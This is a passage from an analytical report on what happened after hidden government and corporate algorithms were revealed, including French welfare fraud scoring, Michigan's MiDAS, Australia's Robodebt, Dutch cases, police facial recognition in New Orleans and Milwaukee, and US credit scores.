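By 2022 the fund had put a notice and the data regulator's opinion on its website. When it requested the code, La Quadrature du Net (2022) objected that these documents gave little or no information about the variables and their weights. A claimant who found the notice could learn that she had a score, but not what had raised it. This was what Pozen calls a shallow secret, and people asked about the scoring.

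The fund refused the request. In December 2022, the commission that rules on access to official documents held that the older versions could be released in full. In March 2023, the fund released most of the code for two of them, one used from 2010 to 2014 and the other from 2014 to about 2020. It redacted some variables in the second because they might "still be present in the model in force", and it did not release the current version.

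That reason makes sense only if claimants could use the list to lower their scores. Perhaps they could for some variables, but a family can't easily escape poverty, or change the fact that it has a child over 19, to avoid an inspection. The fund itself later undercut this argument, as described below.

The organisations still had to find a way to sue over a 14-year-old system. In July 2024 they formally asked the fund to abandon its scoring. It did not reply within two months, which French law treats as a refusal, and in October they challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. This helped with the problem of expired deadlines by giving them a new decision to challenge. The court could end the scoring, but the case doesn't ask it to compensate anyone the fund checked in earlier years, such as 2013.

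The claimants argue mainly that the fund uses far more personal data than it needs, that the scoring discriminates, and that it breaks the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions. The last argument depends on whether a score counts as a "decision." The fund says it doesn't, because an inspector chooses which files to open. It also says that a check only obliges people to answer questions.

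The fund's own figures, reproduced in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, complicate both sides' arguments. Within a year, inspectors checked 28% of people who scored between 0.6 and 0.7, 54% of those between 0.7 and 0.8, 60% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, and 63% of those above 0.9. So the score strongly affects who is checked, yet inspectors left more than a third of the highest band unchecked. They seem to have little discretion over the top 1%. They check almost everyone in that group because their software lists files in order of score, according to minutes of the fund's ethics committee quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*.

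In 2024, the model accounted for about 160,000 checks, or 6.5% of the 2.5 million that inspectors carried out on documents or in person. Cnaf also plays down this scale in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), stressing that the model accounts for less than 1% of its checks. That share is calculated from all 31.5 million checks, most of which were automatic comparisons of data that a household may never notice.

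Under French discrimination law, if claimants produce facts that suggest discrimination, the operator has to justify its conduct. This goes against one expectation from the psychology experiments, that critics of a running system would have to prove it bad. The fund disputes that the rule applies here. But in October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsperson, concluded that the fund had not shown that checking some protected groups more often was necessary, or that its scoring was free of indirect discrimination. The fund's own ethics committee also advised that the fund has to demonstrate that its models do not discriminate (Cnaf, 2025). A rule like this offsets much of the head start that a hidden system gets, because the operator has the evidence.

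On 15 January 2026 the fund published the source code of a new model, including every variable and its weight. It had left out nationality, gender, address, use of its website, and history of checks and disputes, but kept income, which it considers unavoidable. This was the first time it had put such code online. The model was already in use, so the fund was now accepting whatever risk it had seen in letting claimants read the current formula.

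According to La Quadrature du Net, the fund filed a brief five days later that still defended keeping the code secret and did not mention the publication. The remaining dispute is over the 2018 version, which the fund used from 2020 until the end of 2025. The association requested it on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed its next observations. The fund had therefore published a model with only a few weeks of history and withheld the one it had used for years to pick people to investigate. A mother it investigated in 2023 still cannot read the formula that scored her.

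Even so, the lawsuit and the publicity have produced evidence. The fund set up its ethics committee in 2025 and gave some of the claimants seats on it. That October, the fund's statisticians gave the committee a study of the old and new models. In both, people on several benefits, including the minimum income and an allowance for disabled children, were over-represented in the top 5% of scores. The claimants submitted the study to the court, and the fund then argued that its own figures were not reliable.

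Ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected a hearing that spring. In April the fund was still using the new model, and Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) mentions no judgment. The report attributes the redesign partly to a reform under which employers' data pre-fills people's income declarations, so the redesign can't be credited entirely to the lawsuit. So far, the exposure has led to a revised system and better information, but no compensation or binding rule.

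### Michigan: the clock started before people knew what had happened

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a new computer system that cost about $47 million, in October 2013. The agency did not hide the purchase, but claimants did not know that the system could find them guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the file.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarized the plaintiffs' account of how MiDAS worked. The system compared a claimant's statements with employers' records. If they did not match, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking after their benefits ended. If the person did not answer within ten days, MiDAS automatically recorded them as having committed fraud. The agency could then demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and take it from wages and tax refunds.

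The claimants alleged that some mismatches arose because MiDAS spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so that someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have worked throughout the quarter. Australia's software spread earnings in a very similar way.

A federal lawsuit in April 2015 and reporting by the Detroit weekly *Metro Times* that summer made the practice public, and within months the agency stopped leaving fraud findings to the software. It then reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and reversed 20,965 of them, which is the source of the 93% error rate. A fuller, more informative review in 2017 is quoted less often. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but the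 rate was still high enough to show that the agency's problems went beyond automation.

Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the state for damages in September 2015. Michigan law gave them six months from the event that harmed them, and the courts took years to settle which event that was. The state Court of Appeals counted from the notices in which the agency had accused them, and dismissed the case in 2017. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court counted instead from when the agency took their money. That put two of the three within the deadline, but the third, Karl Williams, had sued too late.

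Neither court counted the six-month deadline for suing from the day claimants found out about the software. Six months before the lawsuit was March 2015, when MiDAS had already been running for 17 months. Someone whose tax refund the agency seized in the spring of 2014 would have had to sue by that autumn, before either the federal lawsuit or the newspaper had explained what was happening.

In 2022, nine years after the launch, the Supreme Court confirmed that people could claim damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

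The agency's own review did more for the people it had accused early on. It covered findings from the whole period, and the agency repaid about $21 million, whether or not people had sued in time. The state also moved the agency's director to another post, and the legislature banned fraud findings based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy. On the four outcomes, Michigan did better than Sweden or France. But its system also caused far more obvious harm, and thousands of people whose tax refunds had been seized had a reason to find a lawyer.

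### Australia: the government hid the legal advice

The Australian government publicly announced Robodebt in its May 2015 budget, tried it out that year and automated it in July 2016. By early 2017, newspapers were running many stories about people disputing debts they did not owe.

The method compared the income people had reported to the welfare office with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually covered a whole year, so the software divided the annual figure by 26. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The software therefore treats her as having concealed earnings for the 13 fortnights she was out of work, and she has to find old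 payslips to prove otherwise.

The government had good reason to know that this was unlawful. In December 2014 a lawyer in the Department of Social Services advised that the law did not allow this kind of averaging. The proposal sent to ministers a few weeks later left out both the averaging and the need for new legislation. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed at a level of the tribunal that does not publish its decisions. In 2018 a law firm gave the department draft advice that reached the same conclusion, and the department never asked for a final version.

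Many people complained about the scheme and appealed. A person who won her appeal got her own debt cancelled, but she could not know that her argument would have cancelled everyone else's too. Each case remained an individual dispute about payslips, which weakened oversight even though the programme was public.

The scheme ended when Deanna Amato, backed by Victoria's legal aid service, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging. In 2020 it promised to refund everyone. A judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million of it.

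The hidden advice also affected compensation. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million, on top of the refunds. The judge saw no proof that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. A new government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents. Its July 2023 report described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and set out who had received which advice and when. The claimants' lawyers went back to court with that evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the first settlement.

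Sanctions on officials have been light by comparison. The public service commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could penalise only those still in the service, four of whom received reprimands, fines or demotions. The passage of time hurt claimants but protected officials who had retired or changed jobs. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined to investigate in June 2024, was heavily criticised, and reversed its decision in February 2025. In late 2024, the government began consulting on a general, legally binding framework for automated decisions.

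### Two Dutch cases

Two Dutch cases show how differently courts and politicians can respond to secrecy. SyRI combined data from several government bodies to flag likely fraudsters in chosen neighbourhoods. A 2014 law openly provided for it, but the government would not reveal the risk model or tell people that it had analysed their data. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague struck down the rules behind SyRI for violating the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could verify how it worked. The court did not need an identified victim or a proven error rate. The childcare benefits scandal had tens of thousands of victims. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model, unknown to parents, that treated lacking Dutch citizenship as a warning sign. Officials also demanded full repayment over small mistakes, which ruined families and would have done so however the authority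 had selected them. After journalists and MPs exposed the affair, the government resigned in January 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December, and parents became entitled to at least €30,000 each. Most of that response concerned the treatment of the parents, and it is hard to say how much of it the hidden model alone would have provoked.

### How far did delay limit redress?

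In Michigan, people harmed by the faulty software could sue for damages only if they met a six-month deadline. The deadline would have been harsh in any case, but people would have had a much better chance of meeting it if they had known in 2014 that a computer was accusing thousands of others. Missing it did not rule out a refund, because the agency reopened old files itself. This is close to what the lost-remedies explanation predicts, including its exception for special measures.

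In Australia, the delay kept few people from getting refunds, because the government refunded early and late debts alike. But it made the first settlement smaller than it might have been, postponed the larger one by four years, and increased the number of people who needed a remedy. It is hard to imagine the government launching the scheme in that form if the advice of December 2014 had been public, so the secrecy helped cause the fault as well as prolong it.

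The French claimants found a way to challenge the system despite the time that had passed, at least for the purpose of stopping it. Individual redress is still limited because the fund continues to withhold the 2018 model. The fund could quickly remove most of that obstacle by publishing the code, as it has done for the successor. Some difficulty would remain, because courts find it hard to put a monetary value on the harm to a person who faced an intrusive inspection and owed nothing.

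Sweden is the hardest case to judge. Many of the parents whom the model wrongly flagged lost time, sleep and perhaps a few weeks' income, and even a prompt inquiry might have given them little. An inquiry in 2018 could also have ended like the one in 2025, when the agency withdrew the model before anyone ruled on it. But it would have ended seven years sooner, with fresh data. The agency has refused to release its later fairness results, so a mother whom the model flagged in 2022 can use only figures from 2017 to argue that it treated women unfairly.

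## What happened when hidden police use of facial recognition was revealed?

Many American police departments left facial recognition searches out of their reports. Defendants who didn't know about a search couldn't ask for its results, even though people charged with crimes have stronger rights to see the evidence than parents under investigation by a benefits agency.

In an ordinary search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown face, and the software compares it with a database of known faces, often mug shots and driving licence photos. It returns a list of the people who look most similar, and someone chooses which of them to investigate. In live recognition, the software compares every face that passes a camera with a watch list and sends an alert when one looks similar enough. Either way, officers then look for more evidence, such as a witness who recognises the suspect. If they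 describe only that evidence in their report, the defendant may never learn that facial recognition led police to him.

Appearing on a facial recognition system's list of candidates is weaker evidence than the word "match" suggests. According to the court's opinion in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), biometrics expert Michael King told New Jersey's highest court that these systems find similarities between photos, and that police may set a low threshold so that the list is always full. If the culprit isn't in the database, the software can still return ten people who look like him. One search in an Ohio assault case returned the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon, although the software's maker says the top two results showed the man who later pleaded guilty.

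The Ohio example comes from The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), which provides the best evidence of how often police did not disclose using facial recognition. The reporters asked more than 100 departments for records, and 30 supplied arrest records, covering more than 1,000 investigations. Officers often wrote that they had identified someone "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Coral Springs, Florida, the department told officers not to document search results, in a message attached to each one.

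Miami's police had kept detailed logs, so the reporters could measure the problem there. The department ran 2,500 facial recognition searches over four years. Officers made at least 186 arrests in cases where they had used the technology, and more than 50 of those cases ended in convictions. Only about one in 16 of the people arrested had been told about the technology. The true share may be higher, because the reporters could not reach everyone, and police said some searches only looked for things like a suspect's social media accounts.

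All the departments that the reporters approached had publicly acknowledged using facial recognition, but they hid its role in particular cases, which is the information a defendant needs. After seeing the findings, Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure in future. The prosecutors would not commit to reviewing the 186 old cases, so the change did little for people the police had already arrested. Sweden's withdrawal of its benefits model similarly did little for the parents the model had already flagged.

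By June 2026, facial recognition had contributed to at least eight known wrongful arrests across the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Dividing that count by the hundreds of arrests in the records wouldn't give an error rate, because people who don't know that software identified them can't report that it misidentified them.

### New Orleans: police found a way around the law

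In an earlier scandal, the New Orleans police department confirmed in November 2020 that it used facial recognition, after years of assurances that the city did not. According to The Lens' *New Orleans Police Department using facial recognition despite years of denial* (2020), the department said it owned no such software but had access through state and federal partners. An ACLU lawyer called this a "distinction without a difference". The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use* reported that one detective had apparently tried to identify four demonstrators for trying to "provoke" officers, although the department had said it used the technology only for violent crime.

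The city council banned facial recognition that December. An earlier draft would also have required approval, oversight and regular reports for the city's whole surveillance system, but the council removed those parts, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020).

In July 2022, with violent crime rising, the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches in violent crime cases (POLICE Magazine, 2022). Officers had to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The department had to report its searches to the council and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool". The ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, warned that the ordinance did not ensure that the public would find out if police broke the rules.

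The legal route was slow. In its first nine months, police made 15 requests and no arrests, according to Verite News (2023).

Meanwhile, officers had a much faster option. Project NOLA is a nonprofit that a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, founded in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property, and about 200 of them can recognise faces. The city pays it nothing and has no contract with it. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that since early 2023 these cameras had searched the streets for people on Lagarde's watch list and sent their names and locations to an app on officers' phones. (Lagarde has elsewhere dated the live system to 2022.)

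The cameras played a part in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. In most of the cases for which police supplied detailed records, the officers' reports did not mention facial recognition. The department was sending the council its mandatory reports, but they included none of the cases.

In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Project NOLA stills of the suspect. Lagarde used a clothing search to find better footage of him and facial recognition to find a possible name. After police got a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watch list. A few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted officers, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft. The police report mentioned that Lagarde had helped to identify him, but not the facial recognition or the live alert.

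Officers' use of the alerts stayed hidden for about two years, in the sense that people did not know enough to act on it. Lagarde says he was open about the technology from the start, and he did post some successes on Facebook. But a defendant could not have learned from those posts whether an alert led to his own arrest, and a council member could not have learned how often officers relied on the alerts.

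The hidden use also spread well beyond what the law allowed. The council had permitted occasional searches for particular suspects in violent crimes, but officers were receiving continuous alerts, some of which led to arrests for nonviolent crimes. This fits the idea that operators expand a system more freely while few people can see it, although the app's convenience would have tempted officers anyway.

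#### What exposure changed

The alerts to city police stopped before The Washington Post published its story. The Post began requesting records in February 2025. In early April the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn the alerts off until she was sure they were legal. She said a captain had raised the problem during a review. The reporters' questions may have prompted that review, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

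Kirkpatrick told the reporters that her department was formally reviewing how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had resulted and how often the matches were wrong. After the story came out in May, she asked the council to change the law. "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert," she told a committee, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

She had a strong example in the escape of ten men from the city's jail that month. Project NOLA said its cameras had found two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes after the state police sent it the men's details, which led to one arrest, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI*. The city was also still recovering from a terrorist attack on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day that killed 14 people.

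Two council members proposed an ordinance that would have authorised live facial recognition. According to Bolts, it would have made New Orleans the first American city with a formal programme of this kind. The council postponed the vote several times. Oliver Thomas, a sponsor who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance in August. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that his campaign said the idea needed more study, partly because of a new state law on federal immigration enforcement.

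The council didn't approve the alerts, even though officers had used them for two years, the police chief was asking for them, and the jailbreak had just shown what they could do. This suggests that any tendency to accept what already exists was weak here. But the council didn't clearly reject the alerts either, and fear of immigration raids may have mattered more than any view about facial recognition.

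Without a decision, much of the arrangement stayed in place. Project NOLA kept sending alerts to state and federal agencies. Its staff also kept sending city police what Lagarde calls "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted someone the police wanted, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). An ACLU official in Louisiana told NPR that the city had "defaulted to a private model".

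Police may also have kept requesting searches. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) reports that in November 2025, seven months into the pause, officers were still sending Project NOLA photos of people they wanted to find. He cites emails obtained by the security engineer Matthew Wollenweber that confirm this. Wollenweber complained about those officers, but the department dismissed his complaints, saying that sending a photo was not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that the practice continued into 2026 but says he has no proof.

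Officers became more cautious. Biometric Update reported that, according to Project NOLA, police requests for its video fell by nearly 80% after May 2025 because supervisors had warned officers that they could face discipline. That figure covers ordinary footage as well as face searches, and it comes from an organisation that wanted police to resume their requests.

Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that the group restored officers' remote access to its cameras after Kirkpatrick met its leaders on 4 November 2025, but that the automatic alerts stayed off. Project NOLA had cut off the remote access in September in a separate dispute, over homicide footage that ended up with a television company. At the end of 2026 the 2022 ordinance apparently still governed police use of facial recognition, and the council had neither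 authorised live alerts nor barred police from receiving them through Project NOLA.

The people arrested seem to have gained nothing from the disclosure. Project NOLA says it deletes video after 30 days, so the footage behind a 2023 arrest would have been deleted long before the story appeared, unless someone saved a copy. *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras* (Wollenweber, 2025) reports that the police department said it had no records of using facial recognition. Without a list of cases, defence lawyers can't tell which clients to contact.

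It is also unclear how often the system was wrong. Lagarde told NPR that on busy days it produced hundreds of hits from watch lists of about 250 people. Many of these hits were presumably repeat sightings. But a system that scans crowds can make many mistakes even if it is rarely wrong about any one face. For example, if the cameras checked 50,000 faces in a day and wrongly matched one in 5,000, they would send ten false alerts.

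#### An earlier secret programme

Before facial recognition, New Orleans police had used software from the data company Palantir to predict who was likely to commit or suffer violence. Palantir was working in the city as far back as 2012, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. In February 2018 the news site The Verge revealed the software's use and reported that council members had not known about it. The city let the agreement lapse within weeks.

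Exposure ended that programme but did little to prevent another. Palantir had supplied its software free, the state ran the facial recognition searches that came to light in 2020, and Project NOLA charged the city nothing for its alerts. A council normally learns about a new system when it is asked to approve the purchase, but police needed no such approval in any of these cases. The council responded to the 2020 scandal by banning particular technologies, but it dropped the broader approval and reporting rules that might have revealed the next system.

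There is some sign that the council has since changed its approach. In August 2026 it voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones as the department prepared to expand their use, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Police had announced their drone plans that March. The value of these reports still depends on what police include in them, as the facial recognition reports had shown.

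### Milwaukee: the police admitted it and then carried on

In April 2025 the Milwaukee Police Department acknowledged that for two to three years it had obtained facial recognition results through other agencies' licences, with no written policy. At the time it was considering a deal with the company Biometrica for more access to the technology. Residents and civil rights groups strongly opposed the deal.

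This was closer to a late announcement than to an exposure, and the announcement was incomplete. On 5 February 2026 the city's Fire and Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, held a five-hour meeting to discuss what it expected to be a draft policy. WUWM's *Milwaukee commission finds out MPD is using facial recognition tech* reports that the police department's chief of staff asked the commissioners to acknowledge that police had recognised the problem and disclosed it. Half an hour later, commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether the practice was still going on. An inspector said police were still using the technology "as needed". They still had no policy and had not kept track of when they used it.

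The commission's vice chair called for a moratorium. Later that month the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, banned department members from using facial recognition and said the department would not consider acquiring the technology until it had developed a policy with the commission.

In *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*, an article for the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service, Blake (2026) reported that old cases were still going through the courts that September. The ACLU of Wisconsin had reviewed police reports from more than a dozen cases that the department itself had identified as examples of its use of the technology, and many of the reports did not mention it. According to Blake, nobody knows how many other cases there are.

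### Why did Milwaukee stop?

Milwaukee's police stopped using facial recognition within weeks of the February hearing. In New Orleans, police paused one kind of alert about a month before the story appeared, and the network kept running afterwards. Several differences between the two cases probably contributed to these outcomes.

Milwaukee's police were borrowing searches from other agencies, so the chief could end the practice with an order. In New Orleans, Kirkpatrick could order her officers not to use Project NOLA, but she could not switch off the cameras, which had private hosts. Some hosts, like the bar owner Tim Blake, felt safer with the cameras. Milwaukee's police also wanted the city's support for the Biometrica deal, which gave opponents a proposal to fight and a public meeting to attend. And New Orleans had just been through a terrorist attack and a jailbreak, which made it easier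 to argue for keeping the technology.

At the February hearing, Fung learned that police were still using the software by asking a simple question, without an audit or access to the code. The New Orleans council had written reports, but they gave a false picture. A commissioner who can question an officer in public may learn more in a few minutes than from years of reports, at least if the officer answers honestly.

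Milwaukee's result is less secure than it looks because it rests on a police chief's order, which a later chief could withdraw, whereas New Orleans had an ordinance. It is also hard to check whether officers are obeying the order. The Washington Post reported that officers in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by asking neighbouring departments to run searches for them, and Milwaukee's police had previously relied on borrowed access too.

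### Must prosecutors disclose a lead?

Police have a serious argument for leaving facial recognition searches out of their reports. Their leads come from many places, including rumours, anonymous calls and databases, and most are never presented to a jury. If a search produces a name and officers then find a witness, a fingerprint or a stolen phone, the case depends on that evidence. A spokeswoman for the city of Pflugerville, Texas, said that detectives use many tools and do not list each one. Some departments also want to protect their methods.

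Hidden use can also have real benefits. Project NOLA claimed that its cameras had contributed to at least 34 arrests, while the legal route in New Orleans had helped in a single case that led to an arrest. But that figure comes from the group's Facebook posts, and a police sergeant said that Lagarde sometimes exaggerated the technology's role. Because officers kept no count, the department can't prove that the cameras led to more arrests, which is its best argument for using them.

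Prosecutors in Milwaukee say they treat a facial recognition match as a lead but still disclose it. In a 2021 home invasion and sexual assault case, another agency's search produced about five possible suspects. Investigators settled on one, partly because his former wife identified him, and prosecutors gave the defence all the names. But their promise covers only what police tell them. A public defender there said lawyers sometimes have to work out that a search took place from a phrase such as "investigative lead".

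#### Two courts, two answers

In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court heard the appeal of Willie Lynch, whom a jury had convicted of selling crack cocaine to undercover officers in Jacksonville. The officers did not know the seller's name, but one had photographed him with a phone. An analyst ran the photo through a facial recognition system, which returned Lynch and several other people. Lynch said police had the wrong man and argued that he should have received the other people's pictures.

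The court ruled against Lynch because he could not show that the other people pictured looked like him, and so could not show that their pictures would have helped him. This reasoning is circular, because Lynch couldn't describe the pictures without seeing them. The court added that jurors had compared the officers' photo with Lynch himself. That reason has some force, since the jurors could judge the likeness themselves.

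The New Jersey Supreme Court reached a different result in *State v. Miles* in June 2026. Tybear Miles is charged with shooting Ahmad McPherson dead in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage recorded about two blocks away and a few minutes earlier. He recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran the profile photo through a facial recognition system and reported a "positive match" for Miles.

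The results were less definite than the officer's report suggested. The State gave the defence what appear to be the results of two searches, ten from each. Pictures of Miles took the top five places in one search, but he came eighth in the other. The informant later identified Miles's mug shot as Fat Daddy, and Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in footage taken about 90 minutes before the shooting. Nobody identified him as the gunman, and no camera recorded the shooting. At the scene, someone had handed an officer a note giving the gunman's surname as Collins.

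The State argued that the technology was only an "investigatory tool", that prosecutors would not use the match at trial, and that the informant alone would have led police to Miles. The court still unanimously ordered disclosure. The State has to provide the software's name, maker and version, measures of its performance such as published error rates, and information about the database and the operator. It also has to explain how police used the tool and hand over the original probe photo, any edited copies, and the pictures the software returned as matches.

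Fasciale, writing for the court, said the details could help Miles challenge the people who identified him from the footage, question how carefully police had investigated, or point to someone else on the list who might be guilty. He wrote that such basic information will in most cases be the minimum a fair trial requires.

The trial judge had also ordered the State to produce the software's source code, but the Supreme Court reversed that part of the order for now. Miles can ask again, but if the State shows good cause to keep the code confidential, he will have to show a particular need for it. His lawyer told the court that he didn't know whether the code would help.

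The two cases differ partly because the defendants faced different legal tests. Lynch was appealing against a conviction and relied on *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court case that requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence favourable to the accused. He had to show a reasonable probability that the missing evidence would have changed the verdict. Miles is still awaiting trial in a state with unusually broad disclosure rules, and had to show only that the information was relevant.

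A defendant who learns about a facial recognition search before trial can ask for the results because they might be relevant, but one who learns about it from a newspaper after his conviction will usually have to show, without having seen the results, that they would probably have changed the outcome. The 50 or more people convicted in Miami after facial recognition searches are in roughly this second position, if they know about the searches.

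#### Is a match really just a lead?

The argument for keeping a facial recognition lead out of the case file assumes that officers checked it with independent evidence. A fingerprint at the scene would usually qualify. A witness's identification often doesn't, because the software has already picked someone who looks like the culprit. A witness shown that person's photo may well repeat the software's mistake by identifying them even when they are innocent.

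Police sometimes don't describe a facial recognition lead honestly. Quran Reid spent six days in jail in 2022 over luxury purses bought in Louisiana with stolen credit cards. Reid lived in Atlanta and said he had never been to Louisiana. A detective had sworn that a "credible source" identified him, but the source was facial recognition software. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer pointed out a mole on Reid's face that the thief did not have. A judge who reads "credible source" in an affidavit is likely to assume it means a person with information, and so has no reason to ask for a closer comparison of the two faces.

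Miles's case is a harder test because the State's claim is quite plausible there. The informant had given police the man's username and his former girlfriend's name and address, so they might well have found Miles without the software. But the search results could matter to his defence whether or not the match led police to him. If seven pictures ranked above his in one search, his lawyer can reasonably ask whether they showed other men and whether police looked into any of them.

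Orleans Parish's district attorney, Jason Williams, compared a tip from Lagarde to "Miss Johnson looking out of her window" and reporting a crime. But a defence lawyer can call Miss Johnson as a witness and ask how well she could see. She also doesn't compare every passer-by with a watch list. The city's chief public defender complained that Project NOLA, as a private body, has no duty to share its matches, and if police don't record that a tip came from facial recognition, a defence lawyer won't know to ask for them.

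Protecting police methods is a weak reason for saying nothing to a defendant. Departments that have publicly acknowledged using facial recognition reveal little more by admitting that they used it in a particular case. Disclosure doesn't seem very burdensome either. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave The Washington Post records showing that they had disclosed every use since a 2022 state law required it. New Jersey's attorney general, while opposing wider disclosure, conceded in the Miles case that it was prudent to give defendants basic information about how police used the technology. Police may have good reason to withhold source code, or to delay disclosure during an open investigation, but the fact that a search was only a lead doesn't justify withholding it from the defendant.

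Defendants who win a right to information about a facial recognition search may still not get it. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, accused of an armed robbery, was entitled to 13 kinds of information about the search that identified him. New York City's police had run the search and refused to supply the information, so prosecutors reduced the charges. By then Arteaga had spent four years in jail awaiting trial. He says he is innocent, but he pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge to get home to his children. In the Miles case, the State Police searched its system and found no record of a request about him, which left the public defender's office unsure where the results had come from.

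Disclosure in criminal cases also does nothing for people whom police never charge. Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, raises the question of what everyone else is owed. A man whom detectives visit because he appeared on a candidate list, but never charge, has no trial at which to ask why they came. Neither do the people whose faces Project NOLA's cameras scan on Bourbon Street. For them, oversight depends on a council or commission knowing how often police search and what the searches lead to, and police in both New Orleans and Milwaukee had failed to keep the records needed to show this.

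## What happened when hidden scoring, trading and pricing algorithms were revealed?

Companies also use algorithms their customers don't know about, but some of those customers have a stronger right to an explanation than benefit claimants or suspects do. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, but for about 25 years they didn't have to show applicants the credit scores behind their decisions.

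### American credit scores: the number came out late

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to repay a loan, based mainly on how they have handled earlier debts. The company Fair Isaac sold its first scoring system to lenders in 1958, and in 1989 it launched the general-purpose score now known as FICO. By 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, were recommending it. The industry knew about scoring, and so did regulators, who had set statistical standards for it in the 1970s. But borrowers generally couldn't see their scores, and many didn't know they had one.

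The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people find out what was in their credit files and dispute mistakes. It gave them no right to a score, and in 1996 Congress added a clause saying so. In early 2000 the online lender E-Loan began showing customers their scores for free. Its supplier soon cut off the data, but the dispute drew attention to the secrecy, and California passed a law that year giving mortgage applicants a right to their scores. In March 2001, before that law took effect, Fair Isaac and the credit bureau Equifax started selling scores to the public. A federal law passed in December 2003 let anyone buy their score for a reasonable fee and made mortgage lenders provide it for free.

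Fair Isaac had warned that borrowers would misread their scores or try to manipulate them. But lenders kept relying on scores after millions of people could see them, which suggests the risk was smaller than the company had claimed.

Scoring still received some scrutiny after its late disclosure, because the 2003 law also ordered a study of how it affected different groups. The Federal Reserve reported in 2007 that scores predicted default well, and that Black and Hispanic borrowers had lower scores on average. It found little evidence that scores were merely a proxy for race. But by then the mortgage market had depended on scores for about a decade, and Congress was deciding how much borrowers could see, with no serious prospect that lenders would stop using scores. This is roughly what the entrenchment explanation predicts. Scoring might have survived an early debate anyway, because the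 alternative was often a loan officer's personal judgement, which had its own history of discrimination.

Earlier access would more clearly have helped people correct errors. In December 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 people who had checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five got an error corrected, and about one in 20 moved into a better credit risk category as a result. Nobody knows how many borrowers overpaid in the 1990s because of similar errors.

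### How an adverse action notice works

When an American lender refuses an application, it must send the applicant an adverse action notice, usually within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must give the main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just write that she failed to reach the required score.

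If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the company that supplied the report. Since 2011 the lender has also had to give the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the report. She can dispute any mistake she finds, and the reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate. She can also use the lender's reasons to improve her chances next time, or sue if she suspects discrimination. People who get a loan on worse terms because of their credit history receive a different notice, which need not explain the lender's own decision in the same way.

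Each applicant receives this notice about a specific decision while they can still do something about it. Suspects arrested in Miami and parents in Sweden received no comparable notice.

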